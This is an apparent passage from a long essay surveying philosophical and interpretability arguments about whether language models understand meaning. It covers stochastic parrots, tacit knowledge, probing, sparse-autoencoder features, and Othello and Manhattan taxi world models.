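Other critics of the octopus argument deny that text is only form. Christopher Manning, a computer scientist who studies language, argued in 2022 that connections between words alone provide some meaning. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, has some idea of what the word means. Language models learn a large network of such connections, so Manning concluded that they learn meanings, though less rich ones than a person who has held the instrument would have.

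Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, replies that the person who learns about the shehnai this way already knows what an oboe is. An LLM has only the text around a word, which he calls co-text. He says that someone who knew every relation between the characters in a Chinese book and nothing else would not understand the book. This is the same intuition that underlies the Chinese room, and Manning's opponents need a further argument to persuade people who don't share it. Durt nevertheless denies that LLMs merely parrot. The patterns in co-text come from people using language in real situations, and he thinks these patterns can make up for the missing context remarkably well.

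Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen gave a different reply in 2024, based on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) repeats a version of their example, in which Lucy has never had any contact with the mathematician Peano and her only belief about him is false. She still refers to Peano when she uses his name, because she picked it up from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words can refer in the same way, if the model belongs to such a community. Its training text consists of words that people have used to talk about things, unlike a pattern in the sand that happens to look like writing.

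*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* accepts the externalist premise but holds that speakers' intentions also matter. Lucy can intend to refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so her ignorance is no evidence that reference works without intentions. If a model has no intentions, it may lack what lets Lucy refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen's condition is also hard to check, because it is unclear what would make a model a member of a community of speakers. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) uses the history of a model's words to explain how they connect to earlier human uses, but it also asks whether reference could come about in ways other than the human one.

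Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument establishes something much weaker than comprehension. Lucy refers to Peano but could not describe his work, recognise an example of it or draw a correct conclusion from it. The octopus, too, might refer to coconuts and still be unable to say whether one would fit in the catapult. The debate about reference therefore bears on Bender and Koller's claim that text cannot provide meaning, but it doesn't settle whether a model can apply what it says.

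### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender joined Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell in a paper about the risks of ever larger language models. Most of it concerned biased training data and harm to the environment and the public, but it became famous for describing a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language it has observed, according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means involving chance. Bender and colleagues added that people tend to find meaning in text where there is none, as A does with the octopus.

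The phrase refers to recombining fragments of training text, though people often take it to mean copying that text. A model that writes a new sentence therefore does not refute it. Durt objects that stitching fragments together does not by itself explain how the result could be a sensible answer to a particular question.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" has also spread well beyond language models. Margaret Mitchell objected to this in a March 2026 post, *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*. The 2021 definition supports her title because it covers only language models, which the paper defined as systems trained to predict strings of text. "AI" is a much wider label, and in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) lists programs that play Go and programs that predict the shapes of proteins among the unrelated technologies it is used for. Restricting the phrase to language models does not weaken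 what it implies about them, and Bender still regards claims that researchers have achieved "natural language understanding" as unsupported.

In *🎯🦜*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) draws on Mitchell's post in a close reading of the original passage. Salvaggio points out that Bender and colleagues were describing what a model's text is grounded in, not the whole product around the model. A chatbot might look up whether a train has left. Salvaggio thinks the lookup makes the chatbot more useful but changes little about meaning, because the model receives the timetable as more text.

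In the passage, Bender and colleagues deny that a model's text is grounded in communicative intent, in a model of the world or in a model of the reader's state of mind. Researchers could refute the denial about a world model by finding one in a network's activations, but the denial about intent depends largely on what counts as an intention. Bender and colleagues support the latter by saying that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio concedes that much of the data consists of people doing that, but argues that the text preserves the form of their messages and not the intent.

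He finds the denial about readers the hardest to accept, because companies now use people's judgements of answers to train models to write for an imagined reader. The 2021 paper was about systems that predict strings, and it appeared before such training became standard in chatbots. A model that has learned which answers people prefer has learned something about readers, though it could have done so without representing what any particular reader is thinking.

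### Why tests for humans can mislead

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Mitchell who co-authored the parrots paper), makes an entirely empirical case. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presents her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and that we lack adequate methods for measuring it. She proposes six principles for measuring it better and recommends borrowing from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they cannot assume that a subject solves a task the way an adult human would.

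When a student passes a law exam, we infer that she could also advise a client, because in people the two abilities usually go together. In a 2023 article, Mitchell and David Krakauer argued that this link may not hold for language models. A model is trained on far more text than any student has read, possibly including the exam questions, and might pass in ways that would not help it advise a client.

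Mitchell uses the horse Clever Hans as a cautionary tale. In the early 1900s, Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, and his owner sincerely believed that he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner. Hans had been watching for small movements that people unknowingly made as he reached the right number of taps.

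In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao tested whether Google's language model BERT could choose which of two statements makes a given reason support a given claim. BERT scored 77 percent, three points below the average for untrained people. But the correct statement contained words such as "not" more often than the wrong one did. When Niven and Kao added a reversed version of each question, so that these words no longer favoured either answer, BERT's score dropped to about chance.

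BERT was tiny by current standards, and its failure is no evidence that a 2026 model relies on the same trick, but the test method still applies. Pfungst and BERT's testers both kept the task the same and removed a cue that could have let a subject succeed without the relevant ability. If Hans had kept answering correctly from behind a screen when the questioner did not know the sum, Pfungst would have had to take his arithmetic more seriously. Similarly, if a model kept succeeding under such controls, that would count against Mitchell's charge that it only exploits cues, but it would not affect Searle's argument.

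## The cases for tacit knowledge and for a non-human comprehension

Block allowed that a machine could understand if it produced its answers in the right way. Philosophers have since proposed what that way might be in a language model. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that LLMs can have tacit knowledge, a notion the philosopher Martin Davies developed in 1990 with neural networks in mind. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make the stronger claim that LLMs have forms of understanding comparable to ours, although mixed with much cruder methods. Both arguments draw on experiments in which researchers change something inside a model and see how its answers change.

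### Between conforming to a rule and stating it

Budding places tacit knowledge between two extremes. The first is explicit knowledge. Cyc, an older AI program that engineers supplied with written facts and rules, has it because it finds the relevant statement and uses it to reach an answer. The second is mere conformity to a rule, which requires only that a system's outputs match the rule. A network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform to the rule that cats have pointy ears and dogs have floppy ones, but it might conform equally well to the rule that cats have slit pupils and dogs have round ones. An experimenter could separate the two rules with a picture of a dog that has floppy ears and slit pupils, but the result would still describe only the network's behaviour, not its cause.

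W. V. Quine raised this problem in 1970 against Noam Chomsky, who had explained speech by grammatical rules that speakers know but cannot state. Many sets of rules fit the same sentences, and Quine asked how we can tell which set guides speakers who cannot state any of them. Davies's conditions offer an answer, because they concern the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour.

Budding illustrates the conditions with an imaginary network that has only two outputs, "Paris" and "Berlin". Its inputs are unfinished sentences, such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". Suppose it always gives the right city. It has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if it meets three conditions:

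- Semantic description: its inputs and outputs stand for something. Sentences about towers and cities do so by convention.
- Causal systematicity: inputs that are alike in meaning lead to the output through a common cause. One mechanism handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, however someone words it, and another handles every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate.
- Syntactic structure: the network's representations of the Eiffel Tower sentences share some property that sets off the common mechanism, such as a unit that is active whenever the tower comes up. (Davies uses "syntactic" for physical properties of this kind, not for grammar.)

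A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers but would lack causal systematicity. An experimenter could tell the two networks apart by interfering with them. Altering the common mechanism would change the answers to all the Eiffel Tower sentences, while altering one memorised pair would change only one answer. Block's lookup table also lacks causal systematicity, because it has a separate entry for every conversation.

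A native speaker who says "a small old wooden boat" has tacit knowledge of adjective order if the mechanism that puts size before material in that phrase also puts "small" before the made-up material word "dravic" in "a small dravic cup". She doesn't need to be able to state the rule or even know that it exists.

### Why Davies said no and Budding says yes

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations lacked syntactic structure. Such a network represents coffee as a pattern of activity across many units that varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may have no property in common with the one in "a cup of coffee", so nothing ensures that the two phrases engage the same mechanism. Davies concluded that it was only approximately true to say that these networks have tacit knowledge.

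Budding replies that an identical property is not necessary. An LLM converts each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. She proposes that it is enough for a model to represent inputs with similar meanings close together, if that closeness leads the model to process them in the same way.

The coffee example is weaker against LLMs than it first appears. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, a word's initial embedding contains no information about the words around it. So "coffee" starts out the same in both phrases, apart from information about its position, and the differences develop in later layers. Paraphrases are a harder case because they can have almost no words in common. A model has to bring "the iron landmark that opened for the 1889 World's Fair" and "the Eiffel Tower" together as it processes them. Similar representations don't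 guarantee a common mechanism either. "Hot" and "cold" tend to have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences, but a useful model has to treat them differently. Budding's case therefore depends on direct evidence of common causes.

She finds some in a 2022 study of early models, including GPT-J, by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They first disrupted a model's activations until it no longer completed a sentence correctly, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Activations in the middle layers' multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a network that process one token's representation at a time, were among the most important. Meng and colleagues then changed the weights of one MLP to link the Eiffel Tower with Rome instead of Paris. In most cases, such edits also changed the answers to paraphrases, so they altered more than a memorised sentence,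 and they left most unrelated facts alone.

These results fit causal systematicity but don't establish it. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where Meng's method had located the fact. Budding accepts that the method may not find the common cause reliably, and suggests that a cause could be spread over several layers. An edit also shows only that one change can redirect a whole family of answers, not that one cause produced those answers before the edit.

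Budding returned to the problem in her November 2025 doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* She used the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation to set criteria for what an intervention has to show. She applied these criteria to two methods of explaining models and concluded that at least one of the methods finds tacit knowledge, though she still called the evidence preliminary.

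### Whether a thermostat would qualify

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools until it closes a switch. On a generous view of representation, the bend stands for the temperature. Every temperature below the setting turns the heating on through the same strip, and the strip's states at those temperatures share the property of being bent far enough to close the switch. A thermostat set to 18 degrees therefore seems to meet all three of Davies's conditions, and to know tacitly that it should heat the room below that temperature. Neither Davies nor Budding spells out what a semantic description requires, so their account does not clearly rule out tacit knowledge in a thermostat.

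Even a simple system can have tacit knowledge, then, but the claim that a particular system has it can still be false. A thermostat with a separate sensor and switch for each tenth of a degree could behave in exactly the same way as an ordinary one, but its responses would lack the common cause that tacit knowledge requires. A claim about an LLM's tacit knowledge can be tested in the same way. But if a thermostat can pass the test, passing is very little evidence of comprehension.

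Gareth Evans, whose work Davies built on, distinguished beliefs, which can serve many purposes, from states of tacit knowledge, which typically serve one. Someone who believes that a mushroom is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend, or work out how a murder victim died. An LLM can use the location of the Eiffel Tower to plan a trip, answer a quiz question, or correct a story. It therefore does better than a thermostat by Evans's standard, which requires more than Davies's three conditions.

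Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge. Some philosophers say that nobody can know what the capital of France is without having the concept of a capital, but Davies requires neither that concept nor truth. After a successful edit, a model could meet his conditions for the Eiffel Tower being in Rome just as well as it had met them for Paris.

### Understanding as grasping connections

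Beckmann and Queloz start from the view, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. Wittgenstein described understanding as "seeing connections". A student might know the dates of the French Revolution and the price of bread in 1789 without understanding the revolution, because she doesn't see how bread prices affected it. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding in LLMs and tie each to a kind of internal organisation, using evidence from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

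Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. The Golden Gate Bridge may appear in a model's input under its name, as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", in another language or in a photograph, and the model will predict text better if it treats these as the same thing. Features support this. The activations in one layer are a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with very many dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space, and the point's position along it indicates how strongly the model represents the input as involving, for instance, the bridge. For Beckmann and Queloz, conceptual understanding also includes connections that belong to the content of a concept, such as the one between being a cat and being a mammal.

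State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts through facts that could have been otherwise, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist. It depends on the weights between features, especially those in the MLPs. In a simplified case, an MLP combines the features for "Marie" and "Curie" into a single feature for the person. If that feature's activation is strong enough to pass a filter, its outgoing weights activate the feature for physicists. An MLP can also suppress features, which is how it might encode that the Golden Gate Bridge is not in Los Angeles. Beckmann and Queloz add a dynamic form of this understanding, in which a model updates its representation of a situation as it processes new input. One small model did this with the board in the game Othello.

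Keyon Vafa, a researcher interviewed in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), sets a higher standard for this kind of understanding by looking for reliably consistent world models. In mid-2025 he thought those of LLMs were lacking. A model could contain thousands of correct links between features and still fail his test if other links contradicted them.

Principled understanding connects many facts through a single rule. It relies on a circuit, a group of components that together carry out a reusable computation. The induction head is a simple example. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan and later repeats "Michael". When the model processes "Jordan", one component marks it as the token after "Michael". At the second "Michael", another component finds the token with that mark and makes "Jordan" more probable. The same circuit can continue a repeated string of random tokens, so it doesn't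 depend on what the model has learned about any particular name.

Beckmann and Queloz do not count the induction head as principled understanding, because it doesn't connect facts. Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network added angles around a circle, a method that also gave the right answers to sums it had not seen in training. They call this understanding crystallised, because the circuit stops changing when training ends. Fluid understanding would mean discovering a new rule while working on an unfamiliar problem. They thought LLMs were weaker at that, although models have since become much better at the puzzles they had in mind.

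A pocket calculator raises the thermostat problem again. Its adding circuit also uses one rule for every sum, including sums nobody has ever entered, yet few people would say that it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz stress that the network discovered its method, whereas engineers designed the calculator's. But if an engineer copied the network's circuit onto a chip, the chip would compute in the same way without having discovered anything. Such a circuit would be more convincing evidence of understanding in a model that also had a concept of number and knew what people use addition for. The small network had only the arithmetic, so it is closer to the calculator than the name "principled understanding" suggests.

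### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz qualify this heavily, because even when a model contains a mechanism they would count as understanding, it usually runs other mechanisms alongside it. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" activate features for many sports, including football. Through a separate pathway, the name "Michael Jordan" strongly activates basketball and suppresses the alternatives. The two pathways together produce the answer. Models also use several partial methods at once to add numbers.

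They describe an LLM as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from word-for-word memory to general circuits, and compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ in expertise and mostly work alone. Jack Merullo and colleagues found evidence in 2025 that some of these mechanisms are separable. They removed components that mattered only for particular inputs and kept those that mattered for many. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a passage in the prompt.

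Poor mechanisms in a model can override good ones. One argument says that all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits. Another says that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions. Both are valid, given that there are apples, but models are less likely to accept the second. Researchers found a circuit that processes the logical form correctly, along with other mechanisms that respond to the implausible content and can outweigh that circuit.

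Beckmann and Queloz contrast this with the human habit of looking for a few principles that explain many things. They quote Einstein, who thought science should derive as many facts as possible from as few assumptions as possible. They accept that people use shortcuts too, but say people can override them in favour of a simpler and more general explanation. They would trust a model less than a person with the same record of correct answers, because the model might have relied on a collection of shortcuts that will fail on the next case.

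But the example about apples does not separate models from people very well. In experiments that Jonathan Evans and colleagues published in 1983, people also accepted valid arguments more often when the conclusions were believable. Einstein was describing an aim of science, which most people do not pursue when they judge an argument. People can learn to replace "apples" with a letter and check only the argument's form, but a reasoning model can do the same in its chain of thought. The studies of competing circuits examined a network's internal processing, so they don't show how often written reasoning would correct the error. The difference in parsimony may be real, but it is probably smaller between a current reasoning model and an ordinary person than between a network without a chain of thought and Einstein.

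Parallel mechanisms also complicate the case for tacit knowledge, which requires a common cause. The pathway that starts from "plays" and "sport" would contribute less if the sentence began "Michael Jordan won six championships in", although the answer would still be basketball. If the pathway from Jordan's name contributes most to the answer in every wording, it could count as the common cause. If different wordings rely on different combinations of pathways, the model conforms to the fact without having tacit knowledge of it. Budding recognises that networks often contain redundant parts, and applying her account requires experiments that compare the causes across many wordings.

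### Whether understanding needs consciousness

Many people would object that none of these mechanisms amounts to understanding unless the model is conscious. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, answers them using Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to be someone. Access consciousness is information being available to many parts of a mind at once, and we can describe it completely in terms of how information flows. Masley argues that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on either kind, and that where they depend on access consciousness, current models can replicate the relevant aspects of it. He does not claim that AI has phenomenal consciousness.

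He argues against the idea that mental abilities come as a package, held together by an inner observer who watches them all. He points out that once only people and animals could lift things, but we now say that a forklift lifts things without imagining that it has a mind. He also thinks the choice of words matters, because people who deny that AI can think often conclude that it will never discover anything new or cope with an unfamiliar case.

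If Masley is right, the man who memorised the Chinese program could understand Chinese without being aware of it. The experiments with briefly flashed words support Masley up to a point, because people process the meaning of a word they haven't noticed. But they can't report the word or deliberately use it, and comprehension includes both abilities. It therefore seems to need something like access consciousness. Beckmann and Queloz's account contains evidence both for and against models having enough of it. As a model processes a token, each layer adds its results to a running record that later layers can read, which makes information widely available. But they also find that many mechanisms work largely in isolation, apparently without central control.

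### Whether a model must be able to tell when it is wrong

Someone who calls every red bridge the Golden Gate Bridge is misapplying a concept, and many philosophers think that a system has a concept only if it can make this kind of mistake. When researchers at Anthropic raised the activity of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in one model, the model generated the claim that it was the bridge. We can call this a misapplication, rather than just a change in output, only if we have a standard of correct use that doesn't depend on what the model does.

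Beckmann and Queloz offer two possible standards. Some philosophers hold that it is enough for other people to assess the applications as correct or incorrect, which people do with models during and after training. Others appeal to function. A heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive, so a heart that stops pumping has gone wrong. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training similarly gives a model's internal states functions, because it selects those states for their effects. A state whose function is to represent the bridge would then be in error when it became active in response to something else.

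Function may supply the wrong standard, though. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and people have often written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A model that repeats this myth when continuing a text that calls for it is doing what pretraining selected it to do. Posttraining that rewards accurate answers brings the standard closer to truth, but only where the people or programs scoring the answers can check them.

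Even if the reply from function succeeds, it shows only that a model can make mistakes, not that it can recognise them, just as a heart can fail without detecting the failure. On Beckmann and Queloz's account, a model could therefore grasp a connection without being able to recognise its own mistakes about it. Comprehension requires more, because it includes applying a concept deliberately and consistently. The student who rereads "a leather brown big bag" and corrects it has an ability he would lack if the phrase always looked fine to him. Some models have features that track their confidence in an answer or whether they know about a person. These features might support such corrections, but Beckmann and Queloz describe them as scattered and isolated checks.

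### Where the two positions part

Much of the same evidence could support both positions, since a circuit that applies one rule to many cases is also a common cause of the model's answers in those cases. Budding draws the weaker conclusion from it. On her account, a model can have tacit knowledge of a rule without being able to state it, use it for more than one purpose or see how it relates to anything else. The model could even be entirely wrong about which rule it follows.

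Beckmann and Queloz require connections that hold in reality, so an edited belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would not count as understanding. At the level of facts, they also require that a model can put what it understands into words. A model with state-of-the-world understanding can produce the sentence "Marie Curie was a physicist", which expresses a link between two features. They drop this requirement at the level of principles. For example, the network that learned clock arithmetic could output only numbers, so it could not put into words that it was adding angles.

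## Whether models represent concepts internally

Budding's argument and Beckmann and Queloz's argument both depend on finding something inside a network that corresponds to a concept. Researchers usually look for a feature, meaning a direction in the network's activations. They have found millions of candidates, but it is harder to show that a network uses a particular one, or that its features together represent anything consistently.

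### Reading a property from activations

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. Researchers record one layer's activations while the network processes many inputs, label each input by whether it has the property, fit the probe to those labels, and test it on new inputs. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant. This gives the score w·x + b, where x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is the constant. The probe predicts that the property is present if the score is positive and absent if it is negative.

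Suppose a layer has only three activations, and a probe for the Golden Gate Bridge has learned the weights w = (1, −2, 4) and the bias b = −1. A sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge might produce x = (2, 1, 0.5), which scores 2 − 2 + 2 − 1 = 1. A sentence about London Bridge might produce x = (1, 2, 0.5), which scores 1 − 4 + 2 − 1 = −2. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same. If we treat each x as a point in space, the points that score zero form a flat surface, with the Golden Gate Bridge sentences on one side and the rest on the other. The candidate feature is the direction of w, which is perpendicular to that surface.

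A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a botanist can read a tree's age from its rings, though the number of rings plays no part in how the tree grows. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations along the candidate direction and see whether the output changes as it would if the property itself had changed.

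The two tests can produce different results for the same direction. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a network that had learned taxi routes. Their linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection with 98 percent accuracy. But when they used the probes' directions to shift the taxi's encoded position, the network's next move changed as expected at most 59 percent of the time. They then calculated a new direction for each intersection by taking the average activations there and subtracting the average over all intersections. These directions worked 93 percent of the time. The probes' directions reliably indicated the taxi's position, but they were not quite the ones the network used to compute its next move.

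### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Researchers can train a probe only for a property they have thought of. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched for features without choosing them in advance, using the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic model. Their method assumes superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has activations by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes some interference between features, but not much if only a few are active at once.

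Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to separate the features. This second network rebuilds each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Training penalised it for errors in the rebuilt activations and for too much feature activity. The largest version had about 34 million features, but 65 percent of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token.

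One of these features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues measured its specificity, meaning how reliably the bridge is present when the feature is active, by having another model rate about a thousand examples. Nearly all the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. Sensitivity, meaning how reliably the feature is active when the bridge comes up, was harder to measure because a representative sample of text about the bridge is difficult to collect. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every example. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

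Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge when Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature for the bridge at ten times its highest normal value. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version altered in this way. Its replies began to focus on the bridge, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. This shows that the feature affects the output, but a feature that only made words about the bridge more likely could have had much the same effect.

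Two less famous features from the same study are better evidence. One became active at the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not at the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to other faults, such as division by zero. When Templeton and colleagues increased the feature's activation on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set the activation far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the fault.

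The other feature responded to functions that add numbers, including a function that did so only by calling another one. Templeton and colleagues increased the feature's activation while the model evaluated a function that multiplied 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum. A feature that only made words about addition more likely might account for the explanation, but it would not produce the correct sum of 1 and 2.

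The name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" can still mislead. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, points out that most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already acknowledged that features become less specific at low activations, but argued that the strongest activations affect behaviour most. They also wrote that they had no rigorous way to check whether their features captured what the model computes.

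Later work supported the finding that a single feature can respond to very different forms of the same thing. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 study of a feature for eyes, which responded to the word in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw an eye. But other studies found problems with sparse autoencoders. David Chanin and colleagues reported in 2024 that a feature for words beginning with a certain letter could fail to respond to some of those words, because narrower features responded to them instead. Patrick Leask and colleagues showed in 2025 that a feature for Einstein could be broken down into features such as "scientist" and "Germany". There may therefore be no single correct list of a model's features.

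Thomas Heap and colleagues found a more serious problem in 2025. They trained sparse autoencoders on untrained networks with random weights, and the resulting features scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as those from trained networks. So the examples that activate a feature can look meaningful even if the network has no corresponding concept. Also in 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of finding and steering concepts, and simpler methods did better than sparse autoencoders. These results weaken the case for any feature that researchers have identified only by looking at examples. They weaken the case for the addition feature much less, because changing it had a precise effect on the answer.

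### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

We can't write down everything a chatbot would have to represent, so it is hard to tell whether its features are complete or fit together. A board game avoids this problem. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are full, but working out the colours requires following the whole game.

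In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, written as tokens such as "E3" and "D3". The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, and its only task was to predict the next move. After training, its top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. They also trained a network on data that left out every game beginning with one particular move out of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

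Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 percent, while non-linear probes, which have an extra layer, got the error rate down to 1.7 percent. Because an extra layer gives a probe more power to compute the answer itself, they also tried the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, where the error rate was about 26 percent. Most of the computation of the board must therefore have happened in the trained network, not in the probe.

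To test whether the network used the board state that the probe decoded, researchers adjusted the network's activations until the probe reported a different colour on one square. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. On edited boards that could never arise in legal play, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The network could not have seen those positions in training, so it must have been computing moves from the altered board.

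Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed why linear probes had failed. The network represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so a black disc was "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. A linear probe for black would have to switch between the "mine" and "yours" directions depending on whose turn it was, which one fixed set of weights cannot do. It could still tell empty squares from full ones. About half the squares are empty, averaged over a game, so a probe that identified the empty squares and guessed the colours of the discs would be right about 75 percent of the time, almost exactly the accuracy of the black-and-white probes.

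Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 percent accuracy. Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's representation of the board by adding one of these directions to the activations. Changing a disc's owner this way led to 0.10 errors per position, and erasing a disc to 0.02.

They also found that the network's representation of the board did not fully explain how it predicted legal moves. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a simpler method may work well enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves late in the game, which suggests that the network was using both the board and a simpler method.

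Larger language models give similar results when trained on Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard trained seven models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar representations of the board. But Othello has a small board and exact rules, which every game in the training data followed. Text about the real world is incomplete and often wrong, so a model trained on it might not represent the world as well.

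### Present but not represented

Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptical reply to Li and colleagues' original result. A climate model computes wind, temperature and pressure at many points. Jet streams, narrow bands of fast wind high in the atmosphere, appear in its results even if no variable in the program stands for one. A classifier could find them, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Likewise, the network might not represent the Othello board, even though researchers can decode the board from it.

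One of Beckmann and Queloz's three replies is that Nanda and colleagues could read the Othello board with linear probes, so the network had organised the information in a simple form. This is suggestive, but a network may not need to do much computation to make information easy to decode. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe also succeeded on an Othello network with only one layer. A jet stream might also be easy to read off a climate model by adding up wind speeds in the right places.

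Another reply is that the directions for neighbouring squares are close together, so the network's representation has roughly the same layout as the board. Beckmann and Queloz are cautious about this reply. Li and colleagues had seen a weaker version of the layout in probes trained on a random network, so the probing method could have produced some of it. Nobody had shown that the network used the layout, either.

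Their third reply, that edits to the board change the network's moves, is much stronger. But such an effect isn't enough to show representation, because editing the winds in a climate model to shift a jet stream would also change the weather it predicts. The climate model's equations take the wind at each point and never need to identify a jet stream. In the Othello network, by contrast, adding one direction for one square changes the predicted moves to those that are legal with that square altered. Later layers seem to respond to the square's state as such, which is what we would expect if the direction represented it.

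The Othello network represents the discs, because it can use their positions to work out its next move. The experiments do not show that it also represents the rule about trapping discs. It may execute that rule without representing it, as Cummins's chess program executed the instruction to bring out its queen.

### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that choosing legal moves is weak evidence of an accurate internal model. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each a thousand discs high, a program with no information about the board could pick columns at random and still make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns would seldom be full.

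Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests. The first checks whether a network accepts the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same situation. The second checks whether it distinguishes sequences that lead to different situations, by accepting some continuations after one that it rejects after the other. They applied these tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which they modelled as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks' predicted turns were legal nearly 100 percent of the time, and they usually found the shortest route. But the map that the researchers reconstructed from these routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also performed badly when they had to take detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering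 the real street map, and reported similar problems in networks trained on Othello and logic puzzles.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later examined the activations of these taxi networks. In one trained on random walks through the city instead of efficient routes, they could identify 99.6 percent of intersections from the activations with at least 90 percent accuracy. When they activated an intersection's feature and gave the network a turn direction, the feature for the correct next intersection usually increased the most. The network also encoded the direction of the destination in what they called a goal compass. Without it, the network still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

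Beckmann and colleagues attributed the network's errors to interference between overlapping features. On long rides that were still far from the destination, the signal for the taxi's true position weakened, and the feature for another intersection could become stronger. The network then made a turn that was legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's true position. This also explained many failures on Vafa and colleagues' test of routes to the same intersection. In 94 of the 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the network failed the test even though its activations showed the correct shared intersection for both routes. It made the errors later, when the continuation led to situations it handled poorly.

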